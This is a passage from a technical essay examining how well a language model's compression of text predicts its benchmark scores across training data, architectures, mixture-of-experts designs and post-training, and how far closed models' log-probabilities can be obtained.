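| FineWeb-Edu | Llama | 3.58 | 4.04 |
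| C4 | Mamba | 3.61 | 4.75 |
| C4 | Llama | 3.58 | 4.78 |
| The Pile | Mamba | 3.41 | 4.70 |
| The Pile | Llama | 3.41 | 4.68 |

FineWeb-Edu contains web pages filtered for educational value, while C4 is a broader collection of web pages. The two Llama models trained on these datasets have the same loss on text, but their losses on correct answers differ by 0.74. The Pile models have lower average text loss than the FineWeb-Edu models but predict the correct answers worse, so choosing by text loss would wrongly favor the Pile models.

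MMLU alone accounts for 67% of the gap between FineWeb-Edu and C4 for Mamba and 83% for Llama. Some of that may be due to format, because training on more quizzes and textbooks better teaches a model what an answer looks like.

Architecture mattered much less than data, though it made some difference between the two FineWeb-Edu models. Model size, context length, learning rate and training schedule had almost no visible effect on the curve, and switching tokenizers had only a minor one. The exceptions were some open models from FineWeb's creators, which did not fit the curves. This may be because they use the same parameters to embed input tokens and to predict output tokens, but the researchers did not test this. They also cite earlier work in which gradually adding layers during training changed the relationship between loss and accuracy.

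The tokenizer result seems to conflict with Schaeffer and Koyejo's 85 models, in which bits per byte (BPB) and benchmark scores were only weakly related when the tokenizer varied. But Mayilvahanan and colleagues follow models from early training onwards, so their losses cover a wide range. On a graph covering that range, an effect that determines the order of 85 very similar models could be too small to notice.

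These experiments also measure loss on the correct answers rather than accuracy, which depends on the wrong answers too. One Mamba model's accuracy on ARC-Challenge never rose above chance, but the power law fitted its loss there just as well as it did elsewhere.

Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) build on this result in *Small-Scale Experiments*. They call it the "perplexity-capability correspondence", meaning that models trained on the same data have the same capabilities if they have the same loss. They tested whether this holds for accuracy by comparing two transformer designs that place their normalisation layers differently. On a few easy benchmarks, such as ARC-Easy, both designs followed the same trend of accuracy against loss. This partly fills the gap left by the earlier experiments, but the models had at most 134 million parameters and the two designs are similar. Lourie and colleagues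 accept that changing the data breaks the correspondence, so they recommend using loss to choose between model designs but not between datasets.

### Ninety public models and 9,841 websites

If training data moves the curve, public models should scatter widely, since their developers all use different data. Thrush, Potts and Hashimoto (2024), in *Improving Pretraining Data Using Perplexity Correlations*, found less scatter than that suggests. They took 90 models from a public leaderboard and measured each one's BPB on pages from 9,841 web domains, such as arxiv.org. They assumed that

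benchmark error = f(θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + … + noise),

where x₁ is the model's BPB on the first domain, θ₁ is that domain's weight, and so on. The function f can have any shape as long as it always increases. A plain average of BPB is the special case in which all the weights are equal.

There are far more domains than models, so an ordinary regression could fit the data perfectly with infinitely many sets of weights. Thrush and colleagues therefore use ranks to estimate each domain's weight separately. For every pair of models, they take the BPB rank on that domain of the model with more benchmark errors, subtract the rank of the model with fewer, and add up the differences across pairs.

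Suppose models A, B and C have error rates of 60%, 50% and 40%. On one website, C ranks 1, B ranks 2 and A ranks 3, where rank 1 is the lowest BPB. Each pair of models contributes the rank of the model with more errors minus the rank of the other. The pairs A–B, A–C and B–C therefore contribute 1, 2 and 1, and the total of 4 is positive because lower BPB on this site goes with fewer errors. On another website, where A ranks 1, C ranks 2 and B ranks 3, the same pairs contribute −2, −1 and 1, for a total of −2, so lower BPB there doesn't go with fewer errors.

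With ranks, nobody has to know the shape of f, and one model with a very unusual loss on one website can't dominate the total. The researchers also prove that the totals should, on average, put the domains in the same order as their true weights if a model's losses on different domains are independent. These losses are far from independent, since a model that predicts one website well usually predicts most others well too. How well the method predicts new models is therefore better evidence for it than the proof.

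To test this, they set aside a fifth of the models, estimated the weights from the rest and predicted how the held-out models would rank. They repeated this until every model had been held out once. The predictions accounted for 78% to 93% of the variation, depending on the benchmark. The plain average of BPB over all domains did almost as well, at 75% to 92%. The estimated weights predicted better on seven of the eight benchmarks, but never by more than four percentage points.

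This is good evidence that a relation across recipes exists, though the choice of benchmarks makes one easier to find. Five of the eight are versions of LAMBADA in different languages, in which a model guesses the last word of a passage, a task very close to the prediction that BPB measures. The other three cover everyday physical reasoning and science questions, and none tests mathematics or programming. The models also vary a lot in size, which strengthens the correlation.

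The exceptions are consistent with the controlled experiments. Mamba models fit the predictions despite their unusual architecture, as do models with unusually large or small vocabularies. Many of the models that fit worst were trained on unusual data, such as code, multilingual text or the output of GPT-4. Phi, a series of small Microsoft models trained largely on textbook-style material, is one example.

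Thrush and colleagues developed the method to choose training data, which provides another test of the correlation. They trained new models with 160 million parameters on text from the highest-scoring domains, and these did better than models trained on a random selection. In later tests with up to 1.4 billion parameters, the method helped with raw web text but not with text that had already been heavily filtered.

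### Equal compression, unequal scores

Current models show that the training recipe can have a large effect. In Tan and colleagues' July 2026 results, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and OLMo-3-32B have almost the same average compression rate (CR). The *Olmo 3* report gives scores for the base versions of all three on the same benchmark suite.

| | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | OLMo-3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
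| CR, all 14 kinds of text (%) | 6.79 | 6.80 | 6.79 |
| CR, English encyclopedia (%) | 7.66 | 8.19 | 7.71 |
| CR, other encyclopedias (%) | 7.45 | 8.12 | 9.24 |
| CR, mathematics papers (%) | 6.36 | 6.15 | 6.18 |
| CR, Python code (%) | 5.08 | 4.74 | 4.91 |
| Mathematics score | 36.9 | 67.2 | 61.9 |
| Coding score | 21.2 | 46.1 | 39.7 |
| *Jeopardy!* trivia score | 70.9 | 65.1 | 75.3 |

Using a single suite matters because developers test models in different ways. Qwen2.5-32B scores 81.1 on GSM8K in the *Olmo 3* report but 92.9 in its developer's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). A comparison that took each model's score from its developer could easily show a ten-point gap between equally capable models.

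The average CR hides differences between kinds of text. OLMo-3-32B is much worse than the others at compressing non-English encyclopedia articles. Without that category, its average is 6.60%, against 6.70% for Qwen and 6.74% for Llama. Qwen is the best of the three at compressing mathematics papers and Python, and the worst at compressing English encyclopedia articles. Its benchmark scores follow the same pattern and are best in mathematics and coding and worst in trivia.

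Compression of matched text therefore correctly predicts which model scores higher, but the differences in CR are far too small to explain the gaps in scores. Qwen's advantage over Llama on mathematics papers is 0.21 percentage points, or about 0.017 BPB. On the mathematics line from the 2024 study, that corresponds to a gap of about 4 points, but the actual gap is 30. On Python, the predicted gap is about 6.5 points, and the actual gap is 25. These estimates are rough because the 2024 slopes come from other texts and benchmarks, but no plausible error in them would account for differences this large.

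Formatting failures explain only a little of the difference. Llama scores 12.1 on the Python benchmark MBPP, which is suspiciously low because it scores 28.3 on a version in several programming languages. Without MBPP, the coding averages of Llama and Qwen still differ by 20 points.

For one pair of models, compression predicts the wrong order in mathematics and coding. OLMo-3-7B compresses all 14 kinds of text worse than Llama-3.1-8B does, yet it scores higher in mathematics (54.7 to 36.9) and coding (30.7 to 21.2). Llama scores higher on *Jeopardy!* questions (70.9 to 60.4), as its better compression would suggest.

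The most likely cause is the data that developers now add towards the end of pretraining. OLMo 3 first trains on 5.9 trillion tokens of mostly natural text, then on 100 billion tokens that include many math and coding problems, question-and-answer pairs, and instructions. Qwen3 has a similar second stage of about 5 trillion tokens, with a larger share of science, code, reasoning and synthetic text than its first. Its developers also used older Qwen models to generate trillions of tokens of textbooks, question-and-answer pairs and code. This all happens before post-training, so evaluators still call the result a base model.

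Data used late in training can raise scores by a lot. In *ArchSpace* (2026), two model designs went through the same two-stage recipe, and the second stage raised their average scores on OLMo 3's base-model suite from 27.9 to 46.3 and from 26.2 to 40.5. The models could also handle longer inputs when tested after the second stage, which may explain part of the gain. *ArchSpace* gives no compression figures, but such gains may not require better compression. In Wei and colleagues' experiment, training on the exercises raised the GSM8K score but worsened the loss on web text.

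These leads may not all reflect general ability. OLMo 3's developers set four benchmarks aside until after the model's release. OLMo-3-7B and Llama-3.1-8B are practically tied on three of them, with 63.5 against 63.0 on a set of hard reasoning tasks, 37.3 against 37.4 on a harder version of MMLU, and 23.7 against 24.1 on DeepMind's generated mathematics problems. OLMo's 18-point lead in mathematics therefore disappears on the DeepMind problems. On the fourth benchmark, a set of Python problems, OLMo still leads by 17.1 to 9.1. Much of its advantage in mathematics seems specific to the kinds of problems it was trained on, while its advantage in coding carries over better. Qwen3-8B beats Llama on all four, including 47.7 against 24.1 on the DeepMind problems, so its lead doesn't come only from training for a few familiar tests.

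A few striking pairs could give a misleading picture. Eleven base models clearly appear in both sets of results, six with 7 to 8 billion parameters and five with 27 to 36 billion. The Pearson correlations across them, calculated from the published figures, are:

| Text | Benchmark | All 11 models | Without Seed-OSS-36B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English encyclopedia | *Jeopardy!* | −0.97 | −0.97 |
| English encyclopedia | NaturalQuestions | −0.66 | −0.84 |
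| Python code | Coding average | −0.89 | −0.84 |
| Mathematics papers | Mathematics average | −0.34 | −0.74 |

Seed-OSS-36B, a ByteDance model, scores only 26.9 on GSM8K although it does very well in science and coding, so its mathematics score is probably another formatting failure. With Seed-OSS-36B excluded, the mathematics correlation still depends heavily on Apertus-8B, which is poor at both compressing mathematics papers and solving problems. Excluding both models weakens the correlation to −0.52.

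These correlations are imprecise because there are so few models, and the size difference between the two groups strengthens all of them. Still, compression correlates with trivia and coding scores about as strongly as it did in 2024, and with mathematics scores much less strongly. This would make sense if most developers teach models facts through ordinary text but teach problem-solving through exercises, and the number of exercises varies widely between developers.

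### Mixture-of-experts models

Mixture-of-experts models are the largest exception to the idea that loss alone determines benchmark scores once the training data is fixed. Many of their layers contain a set of smaller networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. A model that uses 2 of its 64 experts for each token leaves about 97% of them idle for that token. Adding experts gives the model more parameters to store information in but barely changes the computation it does per token.

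Adding experts to a mixture-of-experts model lowers its loss, and two studies tested whether it raises benchmark scores as much. In *Parameters vs FLOPs*, Abnar, Shah and colleagues (2025) trained models with different shares of idle experts. The share didn't change the relationship between pretraining loss and benchmark error in language understanding, common sense and world knowledge. In reading comprehension, however, models with more idle experts did worse at the same loss. The researchers suspect that these models do too little computation per token. In a further test, writing out their reasoning helped mixture-of-experts models more than ordinary ones, which fits that explanation.

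*Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks* (Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2025) compared models trained on the same 125 billion tokens of web pages, mathematics, scientific text and a little code. The models had from 8 to 256 experts and used from 2 to 16 of them per token. As the number of experts increased, the loss kept falling on both the training text and unseen text, and scores on TriviaQA and HellaSwag kept rising. Scores on GSM8K rose at first and then fell, even though the loss was still improving.

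Models that used more experts per token were better at reasoning than others with the same loss. A second set of models, trained mostly on Python, showed the same reversal on HumanEval and MBPP. Reinforcement learning on GSM8K's training questions and taking the most common of 128 answers both raised scores, but the models with too many experts still scored lower.

These results contradict the strong version of the correspondence, because the data was fixed and the model with the lower loss sometimes scored worse. Mayilvahanan and colleagues thought other architectures were unlikely to change their conclusion much, but their controlled comparisons did not vary the number of experts.

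The effect may be smaller in the models people use. Nakamura and colleagues found that reasoning peaked at about 20 training tokens per parameter, counting all the experts. They trained on 125 billion tokens, so the peak came at about 6 billion parameters, and much larger models had too little data for each expert. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 30.5 billion parameters and uses about 3 billion of them for each token. It was trained on 36 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,200 per parameter. Nakamura and colleagues expect that more data could allow more experts without harming reasoning.

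Qwen3's developers trained ordinary and mixture-of-experts models on the same data, which allows a close comparison. Qwen3-14B uses all of its 14.8 billion parameters for every token, about five times as many as Qwen3-30B-A3B uses. The two have almost the same average CR (6.53% and 6.52%), and their CRs on mathematics papers and Python also nearly match. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report*, Qwen3's mixture-of-experts models perform similarly on benchmarks to ordinary models that use about five times as many parameters per token. For this pair, nearly equal compression goes with roughly equal scores.

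*No Second Run* (2026) compares several mixture-of-experts models with different training recipes on 13 benchmarks. In three of them, better compression goes with a higher average score. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B averages 76.7 with a compression rate of 6.24% (lower is better), Nemotron-3-Nano-30B-A3B averages 68.5 at 6.43%, and Qwen3-30B-A3B averages 66.2 at 6.52%. But Gemma-4-26B-A4B scores at least 3.5 points lower than Qwen3.5, even though its compression rate is nearly the same, at 6.26%.

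### Why one line can fit many recipes

Compression and benchmark scores can correlate strongly across developers even if training data has a large effect on how well a model scores at a given level of compression. Each training recipe can have its own curve relating compression to scores, but a single line will fit all the models well if the gaps between the curves are small compared with the range the models span along them.

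A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Let s be the standard deviation of scores due to differences in compression, and d the standard deviation due to everything else in the recipe. If the two are independent and the underlying relation is straight, the strength of the correlation is

s ÷ √(s² + d²).

Suppose differences in training recipe typically shift scores by 4 points. If differences in compression spread the models' scores by 10 points, the correlation has a strength of 0.93, about what Huang and colleagues found. If a comparison covers only models with similar compression, so that this spread falls to 3 points, the strength drops to 0.60 even though the recipes haven't changed. If developers start to use very different amounts of practice material, so that recipes shift scores by 10 points, the strength is only 0.71 even when compression also spreads scores by 10 points.

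Recipe effects were mostly small among the general-purpose models in the 2024 study. The main exceptions were Qwen in mathematics and the DeepSeek models in coding, which now look like early cases of a common practice. A difference of 25 or 30 points between models with equal CR would have been extraordinary on the 2024 graphs.

Choosing text that matches the task brings the curves closer together, because training data that improves a skill often also improves prediction of related text, as with code. Mathematics papers work less well for GSM8K, since a model can learn a lot from worked school problems without getting much better at predicting research papers. This may be why Sun and colleagues got good predictions for recent models after rewriting web pages as explanations and worked problems, which are closer to what developers now train on.

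## Does it survive post-training?

The correlations so far come from base models. To judge a post-trained model, an evaluator could measure how well it compresses text, but this is unreliable. The evaluator could instead use the base model's compression to predict how well the post-trained version will do. This works well when the base models differ greatly in size, but among models of the same size it can do worse than chance.

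### What post-training does to compression

Post-training moves probability from ordinary text towards the kind of reply the developer wants. Suppose a web page starts with "Why is the sky blue?" The page might continue with an explanation, another quiz question or an advertisement, and a base model gives each of these some probability. An assistant puts nearly all its probability on an explanation. If the page continues with a second question, the base model might give the next token a probability of 1/8 and the assistant 1/512. Encoding that token then takes 3 bits with the base model and 9 with the assistant, so the assistant compresses the page worse even if it answers the question better.

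Reinforcement learning can narrow a model's predictions further. It typically rewards a correct final answer regardless of the solution's wording, so the model can settle on one way of writing solutions and give little probability to the many others that people use.

Huang and colleagues had another reason to leave out post-trained models, besides this change in what the models predict. They cite a common belief that a model acquires its intelligence in pretraining and that post-training changes it relatively little. If that is right, scoring only the base model misses little. Tan and colleagues use compression partly because base models do poorly on tasks that require following instructions. Post-trained models don't have that problem, so a compression score is less necessary for them.

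Wei and colleagues found that their model needed about 12% more bits to encode the same English web text after extra training on benchmark-like exercises. This gives some idea of the size of the effect, but full post-training could change compression by more or less.

### The same tuning for every model

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, tested both uses of compression on 61 base and instruction-tuned models from six families, with 70 million to 14 billion parameters. They scored each model on 24 benchmarks, then fine-tuned a separate copy of it for each benchmark, using the benchmark's own training questions, and scored all 1,464 copies. As in *Training on the Test Task*, equal practice should remove much of the head start that some models have. Zhang and colleagues say the scores after fine-tuning measure a model's "potential".

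The study measured compression in bits per byte (BPB) on Wikipedia articles, Stack Exchange posts and arXiv papers from 2025. Every model tested came out before then. This part excludes the Gemma models because the study's software measured their perplexity unreliably.

They compared rankings with Kendall's tau, the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A tau of 0 means the rankings agree on half the pairs, as expected by chance. The last column below converts tau into the share of pairs in the same order, ignoring ties.

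| BPB measured | Benchmarks scored | Models | Kendall's tau | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As released | As released | All | 0.48 | 74% |
| After tuning | After tuning | All | 0.74 | 87% |
| As released | After tuning | Base | 0.78 | 89% |
| As released | After tuning | Instruction-tuned | 0.51 | 76% |

A base model's compression therefore predicts its rank after tuning well, but an instruction-tuned model's compression is a much worse predictor. Zhang and colleagues explain that instruction tuning tends to raise both benchmark scores and perplexity on general text, so a model with more of it can score higher and compress worse.

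However, instruction tuning doesn't seem to reduce what a model can learn to do. In one question-answering ranking, the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-14B was 24th as released and the base version was 2nd. After both had the same tuning, the instruction-tuned version was 4th and the base version was 3rd. This fits the belief that most of the ability comes from pretraining, and suggests that instruction-tuned models compress text less well mostly because tuning changes the kind of text they predict.

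After tuning, BPB agrees with the benchmarks almost as well as they agree with one another (0.74, against an average of 0.76). Matching the text to the task also helps. Among base models, BPB on Wikipedia best predicts the ranking on NaturalQuestions (a tau of 0.88, against 0.78 for Stack Exchange and 0.71 for arXiv), while BPB on Stack Exchange best predicts the ranking on GSM8K's school word problems (0.82, against 0.68 for arXiv and 0.66 for Wikipedia).

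Size probably accounts for much of this agreement, since the largest models have 200 times as many parameters as the smallest. Zhang and colleagues also found that a single factor explains 86% of the variation in scores after tuning, up from 70% before, and that this factor rises with pretraining compute. They don't report correlations among models of similar size.

The choice of benchmarks also limits how far the result applies to modern assistants. Models write out their answers on only two of the 24, GSM8K and NaturalQuestions, and most of the others are multiple choice. Tuning a model on one benchmark's training questions is also much narrower than turning it into a general assistant. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) replaces the supervised tuning with reinforcement learning that needs no training set, and finds that this also makes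 model rankings on GSM8K and MathQA, another mathematics benchmark, agree much more closely. So the agreement between benchmarks doesn't depend on supervised tuning, though the experiment doesn't test whether compression predicts the resulting ranking.

### Fifty versions of one small model

Comparing models of the same size is a harder test. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang et al., 2025) cites several studies in which the model that was better at predicting the next token was not better after post-training. In one experiment of this kind, researchers pretrained 50 one-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens. The models differed in their training objective, data mixture and learning rate (the step size of each training update), and in whether the researchers filtered documents by length or labelled their source.

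The researchers then fine-tuned every model on three kinds of task: commonsense questions, questions that come with a retrieved document, and factual questions to answer from memory. For each of the 1,225 possible pairs of the fifty models, they checked whether a measurement taken before fine-tuning predicted which model did better afterwards.

| Way of choosing | Commonsense | With a document | From memory |
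|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary perplexity | 31% | 37% | 33% |
| Five measures, simply combined | 61% | 59% | 54% |
| Few-shot score with a document | 69% | 72% | 68% |
| Trained classifier | 75% | 73% | 75% |

These are averages over 20 runs, and guessing would be right 50% of the time. Ordinary perplexity did worse than guessing. Always choosing the model with the *worse* perplexity would have been right about 63% to 69% of the time, nearly as often as the few-shot score.

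The classifier, a set of decision trees, combines two kinds of perplexity with few-shot scores on the three kinds of task. For each pair of models, its inputs are both models' values on each measure, plus the difference and product of those values. It still picked the better model 71% to 73% of the time on kinds of task it had not trained on. But it needs results from dozens of already fine-tuned models, so it can't easily replace a compression score for comparing a few models from different developers.

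One objection to the perplexity result is that ordinary perplexity penalises models that have had less practice at predicting the next token, even if they have learned just as much from the text. Some of the 50 models were trained by span corruption, which means learning to restore passages cut from a text, while others combined this with next-token prediction. A perplexity based on restoring missing passages did better than ordinary perplexity at picking the stronger model.

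Five models trained only by span corruption averaged 73.8 on the commonsense questions after fine-tuning, compared with 70.6 for five trained only on next-token prediction with the same data. The model with the worst ordinary perplexity of all 50 had the highest commonsense score, 75.4. This difference in training objective doesn't arise when comparing Llama with Qwen, because both learn mainly by predicting the next token.

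A fairer test would compare only models with the same objective. The published figures allow this, although they need some interpretation. The perplexities are all below 1, which is impossible for a true perplexity, so they are probably inverted, with higher values being better. The models trained on next-token prediction do have some of the highest values. On that reading, these are the results for commonsense, leaving out ties:

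| The only difference between the models | Pairs | Better perplexity goes with a better score |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 67 | 11 (16%) |
| Data mixture | 29 | 11 (38%) |

The objection therefore doesn't fully explain the failure. Perplexity is an even worse predictor when models differ only in learning rate. Higher learning rates mostly gave worse perplexity and better scores after fine-tuning, much as higher weight decay did in the OLMo 2 experiment.

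The result for data mixtures is closer to chance and depends on one mixture. The standard mixture gave the best perplexity, but the model trained on it scored higher in only one of ten comparisons with other mixtures. Among the other mixtures, the model with better perplexity scored higher in 10 of 19 pairs. Only the standard mixture included scientific papers and Stack Exchange posts, which may have made the model better at predicting varied text without helping it answer commonsense questions.

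The models' scores are also very close together, ranging from 68.7 to 75.4 on commonsense and from 46.6 to 49.0 on questions with a document. The data also seem to contain mistakes. One model scores 0.15 on the questions from memory, where all the others score between 34 and 40, and two pairs of supposedly different models have identical figures in every column. The exact percentages are unreliable, but random noise would push them towards 50% rather than down to 16%.

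The 61-model result and the 50-model result are compatible, because factors such as the learning rate matter far more when all the models are the same size. Developers choosing between versions of one small model should not rely on perplexity alone, but it can still distinguish a weak base model from a much stronger one.

### Rare correct answers

Average loss can also mislead because some kinds of post-training depend on answers that the base model gives only rarely. In best-of-N sampling, a model answers the same question N times and a checker keeps the best answer. In reinforcement learning with a checkable reward, the model also tries a problem several times, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. If no attempt succeeds, training has nothing to reinforce.

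Take two invented models and ten problems, each with a single correct solution:

| | Model G | Model H |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the solution, nine problems | 1/20 | 1/2 |
| Probability of the solution, tenth problem | 1/20 | 1/1,000,000 |
| Average loss on the solutions (bits) | 4.3 | 2.9 |
| Problems solved with one attempt each | 5% | 45% |
| Problems solved with 100 attempts each | 99% | 90% |

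H has the lower loss and does far better with one attempt. With 100 attempts, G solves nearly every problem, while H almost never solves the tenth. Training H further on its own successful attempts would make it more reliable on the other nine problems but would probably teach it nothing about the tenth.

Chen and colleagues measure this with what they call the coverage profile:

Cov(N) = the probability that p(y given x) ÷ q(y given x) ≥ N.

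Here x is a prompt, y is a response from the data that the model is learning to imitate, p is the response's true probability in that data, and q is the probability that the model gives it. Cov(N) is the share of responses for which p is at least N times q, so a lower value is better, despite the name. If the correct solution is the only response in the data, p is 1. For N = 100, Cov(N) is 0 for G, because p/q is 20 on every problem, and 10% for H, because p/q is a million on the tenth problem.

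They prove that best-of-N sampling succeeds when this value is low and fails when it is high. Loss depends on the average of the same ratios (strictly, of their logarithms), and Chen and colleagues derive a limit on coverage from it:

Cov(N) ≤ D ÷ ln(N/e),

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the model's loss on whole responses minus the loss of a perfect predictor, in nats. For N = 100, the limit is about 83% for G and 56% for H, while the true values are 0 and 10%. The limit holds for both models but puts them in the wrong order.

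The limit also becomes useless for long solutions. It guarantees a shortfall of at most ε in the success rate only after roughly exp(D/ε) attempts. If a model is worse than a perfect predictor by only 0.01 nats per token, D is 10 over 1,000 tokens, and guaranteeing a shortfall of at most 10% would take about 10⁴³ attempts.

Real models do much better than this, and the main theorem in *The Coverage Principle* offers an explanation. Training on next-token prediction improves coverage faster than it improves loss, and coverage doesn't get worse merely because responses are longer. The theorem assumes that the model can represent the true distribution. To apply it to a task, we must also assume that the training data contains good solutions often enough. Under those assumptions, the theorem gives a reason to expect that pretraining on ordinary text will prepare a model for reinforcement learning,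 even when the model's loss on whole solutions looks poor.

Chen and colleagues trained models on a reasoning task about graphs. Divergence kept falling during training, but coverage sometimes got worse. The two predicted success about equally well when models had few attempts, but coverage predicted it better when they had many. In that case, choosing the checkpoint with the lowest divergence meant missing better ones.

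Coverage is hard to use in practice because nobody knows the true probabilities of responses in natural data. Chen and colleagues propose approximate tests for choosing between a few checkpoints. A more direct option is to have the base model attempt a set of problems many times. Chen and colleagues cite earlier studies in which best-of-N success strongly indicated how well a model would do after reinforcement learning.

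### Reinforcement learning

Testing whether a lower pretraining loss leads to a better model after reinforcement learning is expensive with full-sized language models, so Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) used chess in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters to predict the next move in human games, writing each move as four tokens. They then fine-tuned the models on puzzles, each with a written-out search through possible lines of play. Finally, they used reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 if the model found every move of a puzzle's solution and 0 otherwise.

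For a given amount of reinforcement learning, the models' loss in pretraining predicted well how many puzzles they would solve at the first attempt. Over the range tested, each run followed roughly

score = R + B × log₁₀(C ÷ C₀),

where C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, C₀ is a reference amount and R is the score at that amount. Every tenfold increase in compute therefore adds B points. B itself grew roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of pretraining tokens, so models that had pretrained for longer also improved faster.

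The same pattern appeared in mathematics. Shen and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to checkpoints of a one-billion-parameter language model, saved after it had trained on 10 to 200 billion tokens of mathematical text. The later checkpoints learned faster and reached higher scores with the same amount of reinforcement learning.

*Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2023) found that pretraining loss predicted mathematics scores more reliably than parameter count did, both before and after supervised fine-tuning. For example, LLaMA did better than GPT-3 despite being smaller. But models with lower loss gained less from the fine-tuning. The paper suggests that they had already learned more of the skill in pretraining, so they had less to learn from the worked solutions. Reinforcement learning may behave differently because a stronger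 model finds more correct solutions to learn from, at least until it can solve most of the problems. The 2023 result should be treated with some caution because pretraining losses from different developers are not strictly comparable.

The chess and mathematics experiments are strong evidence that better prediction helps within one training recipe. They provide little evidence about comparisons between different developers' models, because all the chess models share one recipe and the mathematics checkpoints come from a single model.

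The measured benefit of reinforcement learning also depends on the number of attempts. It kept raising the share of chess puzzles that models solved at the first attempt. For the larger models, it hardly changed the share they solved at least once in 16 attempts, and sometimes lowered it slightly. Spending the same compute on more pretraining often raised that share more. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard ones, it sometimes brought out correct moves that had been almost absent, but it also reinforced wrong moves. The base model's preferences therefore still affect the result, though they don't set an absolute limit.

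*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) points out that a model's coverage changes during reinforcement learning. Best-of-N always samples from the base model, and the chance that all N attempts fail is at most C/N, where C depends on the base model's coverage. Reinforcement learning samples from the model being trained. If that model stops trying a rare but correct approach early on, the base model's good coverage no longer helps.

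Scores measured partway through post-training can also mislead. According to *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, models with higher scores after supervised fine-tuning don't reliably gain more from reinforcement learning, and some end up substantially worse. High scores at that stage can come from training on simpler or more uniform examples. A base model's compression at least avoids this problem, since developers measure it before they choose any of those examples.

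But a base model has only one compression score on a given text, however many models its developer makes from it. OLMo 3's developers made both a conversational model and one that reasons at length, and the base model's compression score can't predict the difference between them. In the chess experiments too, every extra step of reinforcement learning could change a model's score without changing its loss at the end of pretraining. Predicting a finished model's benchmark score would also require knowing how much reinforcement learning the developer did and on what problems. None of these experiments compares base models from different developers before and after large-scale reinforcement learning, the comparison that would matter most for current reasoning models.

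### Base models that have already practised

Using a base model's compression to predict post-trained scores assumes a clear boundary between base and post-trained models. Developers now blur that boundary by adding exercises and instructions late in pretraining, as OLMo 3's developers did. A model that its developer calls a base model may already have had much of what used to be post-training.

Suppose two developers train identical models on the same ordinary text and have the same collection of worked mathematics problems. The first adds the problems at the end of pretraining, and the second saves them for fine-tuning. The finished assistants could be almost equally good, and the base models would compress ordinary web pages about equally well. But the first developer's base model would score much higher on mathematics benchmarks. It would look like an exception to the relation between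 compression and base-model scores, although the developers differed only in when they used the problems.

The gain from post-training is also hard to compare between developers, because they draw the boundary between pre-training and post-training in different places. A developer who counts more of the training as pre-training would report a higher base score and a smaller improvement. A line fitted to the gains of different base models would partly reflect where each developer draws that boundary.

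Giving every model the same practice before testing reduces this problem. *Training on the Test Task* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) found in its fine-tuning experiments that this also removes most apparent cases of emergence, in which an ability seems to appear suddenly once models reach a certain size. Format annealing applied similar reasoning to code models. In the two-developer example, tuning both base models on the same worked problems should bring their scores close together, as their similar compression would suggest.

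Giving every model the same fine-tuning before testing has limits. A few hours of fine-tuning may not make up for another model's earlier training on trillions of tokens of synthetic textbooks and exercises. Zhang and colleagues used fine-tuning that adjusts only a small set of parameters, and they name incomplete adaptation as a possible reason why the rankings still don't agree perfectly. Many benchmarks no longer come with training questions, and some commercial developers don't make it easy for outsiders to fine-tune their models.

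## What can compression say about a model that has not been released?

A compression score would be most useful before a model's release, when outsiders have no benchmark results of their own. But calculating one requires the probability the model assigns to each token of a text supplied by the evaluator. Anyone with the weights can get these probabilities, which is why most studies so far use open models. For a closed model, the evaluator needs an interface that returns them, and the main commercial interfaces have largely stopped returning them.

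### Who can measure it

OpenAI's old completions interface made scoring a text easy. According to OpenAI's *Create completion*, a request can return the supplied text with log-probabilities. But OpenAI (2023) labelled this interface "legacy" and had no plans to release new models for it. It accepts only three old models, GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, davinci-002 and babbage-002, and OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists 28 September 2026 as the shutdown date for all three. By November they were no longer on OpenAI's list of upcoming shutdowns, so OpenAI has probably shut them down.

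Newer interfaces return log-probabilities only for text that the model generates, if they return any at all. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* requires developers to leave out the log-probability settings unless they switch reasoning off, which they can do with GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6 Luna but not with GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. Users in the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* found that GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 returned values for generated tokens with reasoning off, but that requests for the runner-up tokens often failed.

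According to Google's *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning*, Gemini models also returned log-probabilities only for their own output, covering the chosen tokens and, on request, the most likely alternatives. In the Google developer forum post *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, J_Kvt asked why the feature worked with Gemini 2.5 Flash but not with newer models. The reply was that Gemini 3.x models intentionally no longer return log-probabilities. The Chinese edition of Anthropic's guide to using Claude through OpenAI's software, *OpenAI SDK 相容性*, lists the log-probability field as always empty.

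An evaluator could try to work around this by supplying the first part of a text, asking for one more token and checking whether the real next token is among the alternatives the interface lists. This needs a separate request for every token, so the 3 million characters at which the 2024 correlation levelled off would take about 750,000 requests. With 1,900 tokens of context in each, the model would have to read about 1.4 billion tokens. The interface would also list at most 20 alternatives, which would often leave out the surprising tokens that take the most bits to encode. A model trained as an assistant may also reply to half an article instead of continuing it.

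The developer has none of these problems, because it can score the base model at any point in training on text that nobody outside the company has seen.

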